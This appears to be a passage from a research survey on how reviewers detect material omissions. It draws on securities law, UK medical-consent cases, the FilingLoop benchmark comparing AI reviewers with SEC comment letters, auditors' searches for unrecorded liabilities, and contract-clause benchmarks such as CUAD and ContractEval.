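Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 does cover some pure omissions. It applies to registration statements, which companies file when they offer securities to the public. Like Rule 10b-5(b), it covers false statements and half-truths, but it also covers leaving out a material fact "required to be stated therein". The SEC can also take action against a company that breaks Item 303, even if the omission misleads no one.

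Moab argued, plausibly, that investors know Item 303 requires companies to report known trends, so they may conclude that a company that reports none has none. The Court replied that this would turn every missing required fact into a half-truth, leaving no purpose for the separate clause in Section 11(a). That is a reason to interpret the statutes differently, but it doesn't show that Moab was wrong about readers. Similarly, a doctor who finds no allergies in a clinical note that normally lists them may well assume that the patient has none.

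The Court sent the case back to the appeals court without deciding whether any of Macquarie's statements was a half-truth. It also did not say how to determine when a statement is one. Labaton's *The Supreme Court's Macquarie Infrastructure Decision*, a law firm's commentary, warns that the ruling could encourage companies to stay silent on troubling topics.

### When one patient's concerns count

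The US test uses an imaginary reasonable investor, while British law on medical consent also considers the actual person making the decision. The UK Supreme Court case *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) concerned Nadine Montgomery, a pregnant woman with diabetes who was just over five feet tall. Her doctor told her that the baby was larger than usual, but not that there was a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders can't pass through the mother's pelvis. Shoulder dystocia occurred during the birth, and her son was born with severe disabilities.

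The lower courts had asked whether a responsible body of doctors would also have said nothing, and had focused on the small chance of a grave injury to the baby. The Supreme Court rejected this approach because it is for the patient to decide which risks to take. A risk is material if a reasonable person in her position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

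Montgomery had told her doctor more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. The doctor testified that she didn't mention shoulder dystocia because patients who knew about it would ask for a caesarean section. The judges treated this as evidence that the doctor should have disclosed the risk, since it showed she knew the information was likely to affect Montgomery's decision. Similarly, an author's reason for leaving something out of a document can be the best evidence that the reader would want to know it.

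Like the US court in Matrixx, the UK court refused to set a percentage, because the importance of a risk depends on what would happen to the patient, how much she values the benefits of the treatment, and what alternatives she has, as well as its probability. Like the US court in TSC, it also warned against saying too much, because "bombarding the patient with technical information" doesn't help her decide.

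The UK Supreme Court later limited how far the patient's point of view determines what a doctor must disclose. *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) describes a doctor who considers ten possible treatments and judges only four reasonable. If a responsible body of medical opinion supports that judgement, the doctor needn't mention the other six, but must explain the material risks of the four.

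A checklist for reviewing plans could divide the work in a similar way. Engineers know what can go wrong when a company moves a database. The manager who has to approve the move can help decide which of those dangers she needs to know about.

### What an evaluator can borrow

These cases suggest naming a reader and a decision before deciding what counts as an omission. A reviewer who is asked only "Is anything important missing from this plan?" has to guess who will use the plan and for what. For the online shop's checkout release, an evaluator could name the manager who must decide that evening whether to approve it. An omission would be material if there is a substantial likelihood that this manager would consider the missing fact important to that decision, given everything else in the plan. If she has a known concern, such as one about a failed release last month, the UK test would also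 take that into account.

The difference between half-truths and pure omissions also gives us a way to classify omissions by why the reader needs the missing item:

| Why it should be there | Example from the checkout plan | Where the reviewer can start |
|---|---|---|
| A list requires it | The shop's release policy requires a rollback step, but the plan has none | The policy |
| A statement misleads without it | The plan promises automated tests but doesn't mention that they skip payments | The sentence about the tests |
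| Neither, but the reader still needs it | Nobody has the authority to cancel the release, and no policy requires anyone to | Knowledge of how releases go wrong |

Section 11(a) covers omissions from a registration statement like those in the first two rows, if the missing fact is material. Rule 10b-5(b) covers only the kind in the second row, and neither law covers the third. An evaluator shouldn't ignore the third row, though. It would be harsh to make a company pay damages for leaving out something that no rule required, but a reviewer only gives advice, and the missing authority to cancel could be the worst gap in the plan.

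The class of an omission doesn't determine whether it is material. For example, a release policy might require a reference number on every page. A missing number would belong in the first row, but it wouldn't matter to the manager.

Reporting detection rates separately for each class would show what a reviewer can do. Success in the first row may only mean that the reviewer can follow a list. In the second row, the reviewer has a sentence to question, which could make the omission easier for a model to find than one that leaves no trace, but it still needs to at least suspect that the tests skip payments. The third row is the closest to an open question.

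The "reasonable minds cannot differ" standard could also help an evaluator choose which omissions to plant. If several qualified people independently agree that the manager would need the missing item, a reviewer that doesn't mention it has clearly failed. If they disagree, the reviewer's failure to mention it is weaker evidence of a fault.

### Where the analogy fails

Court decisions don't make a good answer key for material omissions, because a company can leave out something important and still win. It may have had no duty to disclose the fact, as Macquarie argued, or the investors may not have adequately alleged the required state of mind. Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws* explains that the investors in Matrixx had to allege facts strongly suggesting that the company left out the reports intentionally or with deliberate recklessness.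 But a missing rollback step in a migration plan is just as dangerous to someone relying on the plan if the author forgot it.

Lawsuits also tend to follow losses. Macquarie's shares had already fallen, and Montgomery's son had already been injured. Judges try to assess what would have seemed important at the time, but they rarely hear about omitted risks that never caused a loss. An evaluator who took every test item from famous failures would give too much weight to dangers that happened to come true. SEC staff are more like reviewers because they write to companies about gaps in their filings without having to wait for a loss.

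Courts can also decide materiality case by case, with lawyers arguing both sides. Someone scoring a model on hundreds of documents needs graders to agree, which requires a written rule. The Court warned in Basic that any rule making a single fact decisive will include too much or too little. An evaluator may have to accept some of those errors to get consistent scores, but can choose which kind. OmissionBench's graders chose the lower severity when unsure, whereas the Court in the TSC case wanted doubts to favour the shareholder.

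## FilingLoop: AI reviewers compared with SEC staff

SEC staff read companies' filings, write to the companies about what is missing or unclear, and later publish the letters. Researchers can therefore give an AI reviewer the same filing and count how many of the staff's comments it raises. *FilingLoop* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this for 380 rounds of review with models current in autumn 2026. In the two versions of the paper's own system, the AI reviewer raised about a third of the staff's comments.

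### What the staff's letters contain

A company preparing an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, files a registration statement describing its business, risks and finances. According to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019), staff concentrate on disclosures that seem to break the rules or to be "materially deficient in explanation or clarity". They can send comments asking the company to change the filing, add to it, or send them an explanation. The company answers each comment in a letter and amends the filing where appropriate, and the staff may reply with more comments. The SEC publishes the letters no sooner than 20 business days after the review ends.

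*Post-mortem* (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2026) describes the SEC staff's review of SpaceX, which went through four rounds. The staff's first letter, in April 2026, had 56 comments, while first letters in a recent sample of 50 IPOs averaged 22. The correspondence became public 31 days after the IPO.

These letters avoid the main weakness of an answer key written by reading the document. The staff know the disclosure rules and have read many other filings, so they can ask for things that a filing never mentions. They also comment on things other than omissions. For example, a letter from the law firm K&L Gates (2017), replying to the staff for Evolus, a company developing a botulinum toxin treatment for frown lines, reproduces the staff's comments on the first draft. The table paraphrases five of them.

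| Staff comment | Type of problem | Evolus's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Quantify the milestone payments owed to a supplier and to former shareholders | Omission | Declined, calling the amounts commercially sensitive |
| Name the people who control the parent company's shares in Evolus | Omission | Revised the filing |
| Remove repeated information from the summary | Repetition | Revised the filing |
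| Two sections disagree about whose records the accounts came from | Contradiction | Corrected one of them |
| Describe any important patents you license | Possible omission | Changed nothing, because it licensed none |

In the last row, the staff suspected an omission, but there wasn't one. They could only find out by asking, because the filing didn't make clear whether Evolus had licensed any patents.

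### Turning the letters into a test

Zhang and colleagues started with 300 companies and could reconstruct usable reviews for 96 of them, dating from May 2016 to March 2026. All but two of the 380 review rounds concern registration statements. The typical filing is about 112,000 words long. SEC staff made 3,012 usable comments, with a median of four per round, though a tenth of the rounds had about 21 or more.

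One comment often asks for several things, so GPT-6 Astra split most of the comments into separate requirements, using the company's reply and amended filing as evidence of what would satisfy each one. Claude Opus 5.5 audited the results and the researchers verified them, which produced 6,099 requirements. Models helped word the answer key, but the concerns in it came from SEC staff. The researchers left out comments that nobody could have made from the available documents, and requirements that depended on company facts they couldn't find in the records.

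Two AI agents then replay each round. A reviewing agent acts as the SEC staff and writes comments. A revising agent acts as the company's lawyers, answers the comments and edits the filing. Both can read the filing and the correspondence from earlier rounds, but not the staff's current letter, the company's reply or later amendments. About half of the requirements call for facts only the company would know. The revising agent can request these facts from a service that holds the historical record, but the service releases them only if the reviewing agent has raised a matching concern. The agents have up to three exchanges.

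In Zhang and colleagues' own system, the reviewing agent's task is somewhere between an open question and a set of presence checks. Its prompt includes a checklist for each part of a filing. The items include how much money the company will spend on each purpose and which people control the shares held by other companies. Checking the second of these would lead directly to the second comment in the Evolus table. The checklist would help less with the staff's question about whether any doctors running Evolus's drug trials had also invested in the company.

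The agent must also attach a quotation from the filing to every comment, as the rubric for the checkout plan required. The researchers didn't test whether this rule made the agent less likely to report omissions that leave no trace in the filing.

GPT-6.1 Sol grades the outcome. It first identifies which of the agent's comments match a staff comment in both substance and the action requested. For each match, it checks whether the requirements are met in the right document. For example, if the staff wanted a figure in the filing, a letter promising to add it gets no credit.

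The main score is

requirements raised and met / all requirements

The score's denominator includes requirements that the reviewing agent never raised. If the staff had ten concerns, each with one requirement, and the agents raised and fixed only one, they would score 10%. If the score counted only the concerns they raised, they would get 100%, and the easiest way to score high would be to make one safe comment.

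### Results for eight systems

Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of their own system, described below, and three other agent frameworks. Two of these, Codex and Claude Code, are commercial coding agents. The third, mini-SWE-agent, is a simple framework that works with many models. The costs include grading.

| System | Model | Requirements met | Comments fully resolved | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
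| FilingLoop, with learned guidance | GPT-6.1 Sol | 28.0% | 20.8% | $6.63 |
| FilingLoop, without it | GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.3% | 16.9% | $6.26 |
| mini-SWE-agent | Claude Opus 5.5 | 23.7% | 16.4% | $6.13 |
| Codex | GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.1% | 14.8% | $9.21 |
| mini-SWE-agent | GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.0% | 14.6% | $3.56 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.2% | 14.2% | $9.77 |
| mini-SWE-agent | Gemini 4 Argon | 21.1% | 14.3% | $2.71 |
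| mini-SWE-agent | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.6% | 12.6% | $1.03 |

The scores are close together, even though the most expensive system cost more than nine times as much as the cheapest. No system met every requirement in more than 20 of the 380 rounds. Crashes don't explain the low scores, since every system finished at least 99% of the rounds.

### Failing to notice and failing to fix

A requirement can go unmet because the reviewing agent never raised the concern or because the revising agent didn't address it. Zhang and colleagues separate these two causes for their own system.

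| | Without learned guidance | With learned guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Staff comments raised, of 3,012 | 983 (32.6%) | 1,022 (33.9%) |
| Requirements in those comments, of 6,099 | 2,162 (35.4%) | 2,248 (36.9%) |
| Requirements met | 1,481 | 1,705 |
| Raised but not met | 681 | 543 |
| Never raised | 3,937 | 3,851 |

The main score is the product of two rates:

share met = share raised × share of those raised that were met

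With learned guidance, this is 36.9% × 75.8%, or 28.0%. Without it, the second rate is 68.5%. The paper also compares the revising agents on a common pool, the 2,162 requirements raised without guidance, and gives 68.5% without guidance and 78.9% with it. The 78.9% looks too high because it counts all 1,705 requirements that the system with guidance met, although at least 86 of the requirements that system raised were outside the pool. The figure would be right only if the system met none of the requirements outside the pool, which is unlikely because it met three-quarters of everything it raised.

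Either way, the agents were much better at fixing problems than at noticing them. With guidance, the reviewing agent had never raised 3,851 (87.6%) of the 4,394 requirements that remained unmet. If the revising agent had fixed everything it was asked to, the score would have risen from 28.0% to only 36.9%. If the reviewing agent had raised everything and the revising agent had kept its success rate, the score would have been 75.8%.

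The second calculation assumes that the concerns the agent missed are as easy to fix as the ones it found. Even on that assumption, about 930 of the 3,851 would still have gone unmet if they had been noticed. So failing to notice was the first obstacle for 87.6% of the unmet requirements, but noticing them wouldn't have been enough to meet them all.

Conversely, some of the 543 apparent failures to fix may have started as failures to notice. When the reviewing agent's comment matches one from the staff, the scoring credits the agent with raising every requirement in the staff's version, including any it missed.

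### A success and a failure

In one of the paper's case studies, a company's draft reported that revenue had grown by $1,501.3 million in 2019 but didn't give a separate figure for the contribution of acquired businesses. The reviewing agent asked about acquisitions as part of a broader question about revenue and expenses. The revising agent requested and received figures showing that one acquired business, Pacific Union, had contributed $362.6 million, or 15% of the year's revenue. The revenue increase from another, Paragon, was less than 5% of the company's revenue. The revising agent put the first figure in the filing and the second in its letter to the staff, which met both requirements. It also avoided the new error of presenting Pacific Union's revenue as growth.

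Here the reviewing agent had a sentence to question, the one about revenue growth, which may have made the omission easier to notice.

The failure comes from a later round of the Evolus review. The filing gave an estimated value of $43.1 million for a promissory note and the payments owed to former shareholders, but not the cash amounts in the contract. The reviewing agent asked for the payment obligations and the size of the note. The revising agent obtained and added both amounts, about $9.2 million due on approval of the drug and $20 million for the note. The agent had also received the company's reasons for keeping the exact royalty rates confidential but left them out of its letter, so two of the five requirements failed.

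Zhang and colleagues reasonably treat this as a failure to use available evidence. But as they describe it, the reviewing agent didn't ask for an explanation of the missing rates. A more specific request might have prompted one.

The case also shows that noticing what is missing is easier in a follow-up round than in a first round. In their first letter, the staff had already asked Evolus to quantify the payments to former shareholders, and the agents could read earlier correspondence. The 380 rounds come from 98 reviews, so at least 282 are follow-ups. But the reviewing agent is prompted to review each filing as if for the first time, whereas staff in a follow-up round may have only a few remaining questions. Separate results for first rounds would show how well the agent does without the staff's earlier comments.

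### Why learned guidance helped mostly with fixing

The agents learn from earlier rounds in only one of FilingLoop's two versions. In that version, after each batch of up to 16 rounds, a model reads the scores, including which staff concerns the reviewing agent missed, and writes advice for each agent to use in later batches. The advice contains procedures, such as searching the whole filing for statements that contradict an edit, but can't include facts about particular companies.

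With learned guidance, the agents raised 86 more requirements and met 224 more, so the number raised but not met fell by 138. The share of staff comments that the agents raised went up by only 1.3 percentage points, while the share of raised requirements that they met went up by 7.3 points. The researchers ran the comparison once, with the rounds in one order, so the small gain in comments raised might not appear in a second run.

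General advice would plausibly help more with fixing than with finding omissions. "Check that every part of the request appears in the final document" applies to any comment. Advice to look harder for omissions doesn't specify which ones to look for, and a lesson about one company's drug trials may be little use with the next company's mortgages. The experiment can't confirm this explanation because both agents received new advice at the same time.

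### Is a third a low score?

The grader could have scored the reviewing agent too low by missing good comments that were worded differently. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the grader manually but didn't measure how often it agreed with people or test whether another model would give the same grades. GPT-6.1 Sol also graded its own work in four of the eight systems.

Still, grading errors would have to be very common to overturn the main finding. Failures to fix would be as common as failures to notice only if the grader had been wrong about roughly 70% of the 3,851 requirements counted as never raised. This assumes the revising agent met the usual 75.8% of the misgraded requirements. But a moderate error rate could easily change the "one-third" figure.

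The comparison also lacks a second human reviewer. Another SEC employee reading the same filing would not write the same letter. Baugh, Kim and Lee (2018), in *The Effect of SEC Reviewers on Comment Letters and Financial Reporting Quality*, found that a reviewer at the 75th percentile for strictness raised 2.52 more topics per letter than one at the 25th. The average letter had 5.94 topics. Do and Zhang, in *Styles of Regulators*, found a 44.2% difference between reviewers at the same percentiles in reviews of annual reports, even though a second staff member normally checks the first one's comments for consistency.

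Suppose a lenient reviewer raises 4.7 topics and a strict one raises 7.2, based on the gap Baugh and colleagues found, centred on the average. Even if the strict reviewer raised every topic the lenient one did, the lenient reviewer would match only 65% of the strict reviewer's list. The real overlap could be much lower, because two reviewers may also choose different topics. Neither study had two people review the same filing independently, so nobody knows whether a human would score 40% or 80% on FilingLoop. A score of a third is low compared with the staff's full list, but it may be closer to what another expert would achieve.

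Some of the concerns the agent missed may have been minor, because SEC staff can ask for something without establishing that it passes the legal test of materiality. FilingLoop gives every requirement equal weight. Platt (2026), a law professor who wants the SEC to abolish or cut back its review of IPO filings, argues that the benefit to investors is often doubtful, citing studies in which staff comments reduced neither the underpricing of new shares nor investor class actions. These are indirect measures, however, and a comment could fill a real gap without affecting either.

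The one-third figure also covers more than omissions. Zhang and colleagues classify requirements by what the company has to do: 76.5% call for a change to the filing, 17.6% for an explanation to the staff, and the rest for supporting documents or commitments. These categories don't separate omissions from commission errors, since adding a missing payment and deleting a repeated paragraph are both changes to the filing. The paper doesn't give that breakdown, so we can't tell whether the reviewing agent has the same difficulty with omissions as the judges in OmissionBench.

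We also can't tell how many needless comments the agent made. A comment the staff didn't make could still be valid, since they may have missed the problem or let it pass. The grader was supposed to identify unfounded comments, but the paper doesn't report how many there were, and the main score doesn't penalise them. The study has no filings known to be complete that could serve as controls. The researchers rightly excluded 93 records from the ends of reviews, because the SEC's decision to let an offering proceed doesn't show that nothing is missing, and the SEC warns that its review doesn't guarantee a complete filing. FilingLoop can therefore estimate how often the agent catches the staff's concerns, but not how often it raises false alarms.

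Finally, the models may have seen some of the answers during training. The SEC (2011) has published comment letters since May 2005, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the training data could include the filings and letters. Such exposure would tend to raise the scores, so it can't explain why they are low, but it makes it harder to know how an agent would do on a filing that no one has reviewed yet. Researchers could check by testing models only on letters published after their training ended, such as the SpaceX correspondence for any model trained before July 2026.

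## How auditors test for what is not in the accounts

SEC staff can ask a company what its filing leaves out, but they mostly depend on the company for the answer. Auditors can also inspect the company's records and write to its suppliers. They look for missing debts, among other things, because leaving out debts makes a company look healthier than it is. Checking the existing entries can't reveal a missing one, so auditors start from other records, such as later payments, and look for the matching entries in the accounts.

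### The completeness assertion

When managers publish a company's accounts, they implicitly make claims about those accounts that auditors call assertions. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing companies listed in the United States. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, sorts assertions into five categories. Existence or occurrence means that the assets, debts and transactions in the accounts are real. Completeness means that the accounts include every transaction and account they should. The other three cover amounts, legal rights and presentation.

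Suppose L is the set of debts in a company's ledger, its internal record of transactions, and T is the set of debts it really owes. A fake invoice in the ledger adds a debt to L that is not in T, which violates the existence assertion. If someone leaves a real invoice in a drawer and never records it, the debt is missing from L, which violates the completeness assertion. T minus L, the debts missing from the ledger, has the same form as E minus D, the essentials missing from a document.

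Auditors can't find a missing transaction by sampling the ledger, because every item they pick is already recorded there. If 3% of a company's purchases are missing from its ledger, a random sample of 60 from all its purchases has an 84% chance of including at least one missing purchase (1 − 0.97⁶⁰). A sample of 60 ledger entries has no chance of including one, and checking every entry wouldn't help. The PCAOB's *AS 2301*, on how auditors should respond to risks, gives the general rule that doing more of a procedure can't address a risk unless the evidence is reliable and relevant.

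Overstatements and understatements also differ in how large they can be. A recorded debt of $5,000 can be too high by at most $5,000 but too low by any amount, so a small balance can still contain a large error.

### Two directions of testing

Auditors therefore test in both directions.

| Direction | Where the auditor starts | What she looks for | What she can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger to documents | A recorded debt to a timber supplier | An invoice, and proof that the timber arrived | A debt that isn't real |
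| Documents to ledger | A warehouse record of a timber delivery | The matching debt in the ledger | A real debt that is missing |

Many countries use the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), in which ISA 500 covers evidence. Australia's version, the AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 500 Audit Evidence*, explains that testing the recorded debts to suppliers can show whether a company has overstated them, but "would not be relevant" to whether it has understated them. The AUASB's version of ISA 330 adds that a completeness test may start from items the auditor expects to find in an account.

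An auditor can sometimes tell from the calendar which entries should be in the accounts. McGraw Hill's *Auditing the Purchasing Process*, a textbook chapter, describes a clothing company that adds to its property tax debt every month. An auditor who knows this expects 12 entries a year and would notice if there were only 11. Most purchases don't follow a schedule, so the auditor needs some other record of them.

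The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the ISAs, is revising these standards. In August, it proposed new versions of ISA 330 and ISA 500 (IAASB, 2026). Its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives target dates of late 2027 for the final texts of both and early 2028 for a revised ISA 505, which covers letters to outside parties. The existing versions of all three still apply.

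### The search for unrecorded liabilities

Suppose a furniture maker closes its books on December 31, and its auditor arrives at the end of February. She wants to know whether the year-end accounts leave out anything the company owed. The first step in the McGraw Hill chapter is to ask managers how they make sure they record all debts at year-end. Their answers can help her decide where to look, but under PCAOB standards and the ISAs, answers alone are not normally sufficient evidence.

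The auditor then looks at what the company paid after the year end. On January 20 it paid a haulier $1,900. The invoice shows the haulier did the work on December 29, so the company already owed the money on December 31, and the year-end accounts should include the debt. This test works because a company usually still has to pay a debt it left out of its accounts.

Some December debts will still be unpaid in February. To find them, the auditor goes through unmatched purchase orders, invoices and receiving reports (the forms warehouse staff fill in when goods arrive). A receiving report with no invoice may mean that the accounts department never recorded the debt for those goods.

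Suppliers also keep their own records, and many send customers a monthly statement. Suppose a timber supplier's December statement shows that the furniture maker owes $48,000, while the furniture maker's ledger shows $31,000. The auditor finds that $12,000 of the difference is a payment still in the post and the other $5,000 is an invoice missing from the ledger.

The auditor can also write to suppliers directly and ask what the company owes them, a procedure called confirmation. The PCAOB's *AS 2310*, which applies to fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025, gives debts to suppliers as an example of what confirmation can test for completeness. The auditor must send the letters and receive the replies herself, which makes it harder for the company to alter them.

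The McGraw Hill chapter recommends writing to suppliers with small or zero balances as well. If the company left out every invoice from a supplier, its ledger will show a zero balance for that supplier, and an auditor who writes only to the suppliers with the largest recorded balances would never contact it. The AUASB's sampling standard requires every unit in the population to have a chance of selection. One way to do this is to choose suppliers by how much the company bought from them during the year.

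An auditor's letter to a supplier can state a balance and ask whether it is right, or leave a blank for the supplier to fill in. The PCAOB says blank forms may give more reliable evidence, but fewer suppliers may return them because they take more effort. In AI review, however, judges have done better when asked whether a particular item is present than when asked an open question. A supplier can answer an open question well because it can look up its unpaid invoices, but a model reviewing a plan has no such list.

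In a third kind of letter, the auditor asks the supplier to reply only if the stated balance is wrong. The PCAOB doesn't accept these letters alone as sufficient evidence. No reply could mean that the supplier agrees or that nobody opened the letter. Similarly, a reviewer that reports no omissions may not have looked for any.

### From a sample to an estimate

Suppose the furniture maker made 400 payments in January and February, totalling $2 million. Ten of them were over $50,000 each and came to $800,000. The auditor checks all ten and finds that one paid for $60,000 of machine parts that arrived in December but aren't in the year-end debts. She then checks a random sample of 60 from the other 390 payments. Those 390 total $1.2 million, and the 60 in the sample total $180,000. Here are five of the 60:

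| Payment | What it was for | When the company received it | In the year-end debts? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | Timber | December 19 | Yes | Correct |
| $3,100 | Paint | January 8 | No | Correct |
| $1,900 | Haulage | December 29 | No | Omission |
| $2,000 | Electricity | December | No | Omission |
| $1,500 | Repairs | December 12 | No | Omission |

The debt for the paint isn't in the December accounts, but this isn't an omission, because the paint didn't arrive until January.

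The other 55 payments in the sample raise no problems. The sample therefore contains $5,400 of omitted debts, or 3% of its value. The auditor applies that rate to all the smaller payments:

projected understatement = (5,400 / 180,000) × 1,200,000 = $36,000

She adds the $60,000 from the large payments, which brings her estimate to $96,000. She doesn't scale up the $60,000, because she chose those payments for their size and checked every one. Under AS 1105, auditors can't project results from items they chose for a particular characteristic.

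The $36,000 is rough because it comes from only three omissions, and the true amount could plausibly be half or double that. If the auditor has decided that an error of $100,000 would be material to the people who use the accounts, an estimate of $96,000 shouldn't reassure her.

The estimate also covers only debts that the company had paid by the end of February. A bill that the company is still disputing, or that it paid from a bank account the auditor doesn't know about, could not have been in the sample.

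### Checking the outside record

The receiving reports and the list of later payments may also be incomplete. If the warehouse staff didn't fill in a report for a delivery, comparing the reports with the ledger won't reveal the missing debt. AS 1105 therefore directs auditors who use information produced by the company to test either its accuracy and completeness or the company's controls over them.

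Auditors can check for gaps in serial numbers. If the December receiving reports run from 4,101 to 4,260 and number 4,187 is missing, the auditor asks for it. This can expose a report that someone removed, but not a delivery that never had a report. In 2023 the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a professional body that reviews audits, criticised auditors for testing sales only by checking that the invoice numbers ran in order, because this confirmed only that the accounting system could number invoices in sequence.

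Another check is a reconciliation, which compares two records and explains any difference. For example, if the furniture maker's list of payments totals $2 million but its bank statements show $2.1 million going out, the list is missing $100,000 of payments.

The two records need to have different origins. The ACCA also questioned auditors' reliance on tax returns to show that sales figures were complete. If a company prepares its tax return from its sales ledger, a sale missing from the ledger will be missing from the return too, and the two will agree. OmissionBench raises a similar concern, because both the benchmark and the pipeline used a model to determine what a clinical note should contain.

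Bank statements come from outside the company, but the auditor still has to know which accounts exist. The ACCA suggests watching the client log in to online banking, in case an unfamiliar account appears. Under AS 2310, auditors should also consider asking banks about loans, credit lines and guarantees.

Under AS 1105, when a company forwards an outside record electronically, auditors should test whether the company has changed it or test the controls that would prevent such changes. In October 2025 guidance, PCAOB staff gave an example in which they would not object if an auditor skipped the separate test.

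No record proves that all the others are complete. Auditors aim for reasonable assurance, and they get more of it when records from different sources agree than from any one record alone.

### Crazy Eddie's missing debts

In 1989 the SEC accused Eddie Antar, founder of the American electronics chain Crazy Eddie, and six former executives of a scheme to inflate inventory and cover up losses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *P.M. Briefing: Crazy Eddie Founder Charged*. Sam E. Antar, the company's former chief financial officer, who took part in the fraud, has since described how the company also understated its debts to suppliers.

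One method of fraud described in White Collar Fraud's *Crazy Eddie Fraud* was to receive goods before the end of an accounting period but leave the debt for them out of that period's accounts. This raises profit if the company counts the goods as stock. An auditor searching for unrecorded liabilities could have taken the last receiving reports of the year and looked for the matching debts in the accounts.

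The other method used debit memos, which record a reduction in what a company owes a supplier, such as a discount. Crazy Eddie began recording discounts when it considered them earned, instead of waiting for suppliers to credit them. Antar used the change to add $20 million of fake discounts and allowances. On his site, White Collar Fraud, he writes that this cut the company's recorded debts to suppliers from about $70 million to $50 million.

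Supplier statements or confirmations would probably have exposed the fake discounts, because a supplier that never gave a discount would still list the full amount. Unlike an unrecorded invoice, the fake discounts also left a trace in the ledger, so an auditor could have found the fraud by starting from the debit memos and asking for evidence that suppliers had agreed to them.

The totals also contained a warning sign. Sales in comparable stores fell by 1.5% in the 1987 fiscal year while their inventory rose by 92.55%, according to White Collar Fraud's *Crazy Eddie Red Flags*. A company with that much more unsold stock would normally owe its suppliers more, but the fake discounts lowered Crazy Eddie's debts relative to its inventory. Comparing debts with inventory can suggest that debts are missing without identifying them.

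In White Collar Fraud's *Sarbanes-Oxley and Crazy Eddie*, Antar blames the auditors for skipping basic tests that he says would have uncovered at least some of the fraud. The debt figures are his own, and the tests might not have worked as well as he suggests, because a supplier that wanted to keep a large customer might have confirmed a false balance. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether the people they ask to confirm balances have such incentives.

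### Mistakes in practice

The ACCA's 2023 list of common deficiencies shows that trained auditors still test in the wrong direction. Some sampled sales from ledger reports instead of from orders or till rolls. Some checked recorded debts to suppliers against invoices but didn't look for unrecorded ones. Others treated a small balance as low risk without considering what it might leave out. The ACCA calls completeness a common issue that it has raised before but doesn't say how many audits had these problems, so the list is weak evidence about how often completeness tests fail.

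Software can now replace sampling in some tests. AS 1105 allows auditors to check a whole population when they can automate the procedure effectively. The PCAOB has amended AS 1105 and AS 2301 to cover audits that use such technology (Federal Register, 2024). By checking the ledger for every receiving report and later payment, a program or an AI model could find omissions that a sample of 60 would miss, provided those records are complete. It still couldn't find an unrecorded debt by comparing every ledger entry with its invoice.

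### What carries over to other documents

A reviewer of other documents can also start from a list drawn from another source and look for each item in the document. The OmissionBench pipeline does this with the facts in a transcript. A lawyer could go through the emails in which two companies agreed on terms and look for each term in the contract. An evaluator reviewing the plan to move a customer database could list every program that uses the database and check that the plan covers each one. She would then need to check the list itself, perhaps against a log of which programs had connected to the database in the past year.

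These methods would not reveal that the plan has no rollback step. Debts are easier to find because they come from transactions, which usually leave records, and because the supplier wants to be paid. A missing rollback step involves no transaction or creditor. Reports on earlier migrations might mention one, but they mostly cover problems that have already happened. Missing arguments are hard to find for a similar reason, since there is no file of every serious objection for a reviewer to sample.

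The auditor's projection also requires a defined population. If a plan lacks 2 of the 20 items on a checklist, we can't conclude that it lacks 10% of everything it needs, because the 20 items aren't a random sample. They are the items that the people who wrote the checklist thought of, and estimating what those people missed takes other methods.

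## Contracts and clinical trials checked against a fixed list

Lawyers have lists of what to look for in contracts, and medical researchers have lists for reports of clinical trials. A model given such a list doesn't have to come up with the items, but it still has to search a long document for each one and decide whether what it finds is enough. In tests, models often marked items as missing when they were present, or as present when they were missing. Which mistake they made probably depended partly on how researchers asked the question.

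### The 41 clause types in CUAD

When one company buys another, its lawyers read the other company's contracts for terms that could cause trouble, such as a customer's right to cancel if the supplier changes hands. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset for automating some of this reading. It covers 41 types of clause that lawyers pay particular attention to. After training, law students marked every passage of each type. The dataset has 510 contracts and 13,101 marked clauses, according to *MExAS* (2026), a benchmark that reuses it. On average, one type of clause takes up about 0.25% of a contract, and some contracts run to well over 100 pages.

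CUAD lists things to look for in a contract, but a contract doesn't need all of them. For example, a contract can be complete without a non-compete clause, and the company that the clause would have restricted may prefer not to have one. CUAD can test whether a model detects that a clause is absent, but someone still has to decide whether the absence matters to the client.

The list also has no questions about confidentiality or how the parties will settle disputes. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) cites a construction case, *Perini*, in which a contract had no waiver of consequential damages (indirect losses, such as lost profits). The omission led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than 20 times the contract's fee. None of the 41 questions directly covers such a waiver, so a model could answer all of them correctly without checking for one.

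### False absence claims

*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 4,128 contract-question pairs, using 102 CUAD contracts. The model reads the whole contract and copies out the sentences that answer the question. It is instructed to respond "No related clause" if it finds none. This response is correct for 70% of the pairs. In the other 30%, the contract does contain a relevant clause, so the response is a false claim of absence.

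Liu and colleagues report how often each model made this mistake, but not how often it made the opposite one, quoting a clause when the contract had none of that type. We can work that out from the F1 and F2 scores they give. F2 is a version of F1 that puts more weight on recall. If P is precision and R is recall,

1/P + 1/R = 2/F1

1/P + 4/R = 5/F2

GPT-4.1 had an F1 of 0.641 and an F2 of 0.672, so its precision was about 60% and its recall about 69%. It therefore quoted about 860 of the roughly 1,240 clauses in full, but it also quoted something for about 585 (20%) of the 2,890 questions with no clause to find. The last column of the table comes from the same calculation.

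| Model | F1 | Clause present, reported absent | Clause absent, something quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.188 | 0.0% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.497 | 1.1% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.523 | 2.5% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.641 | 7.1% | 20% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 0.540 | 11.0% | 14% |
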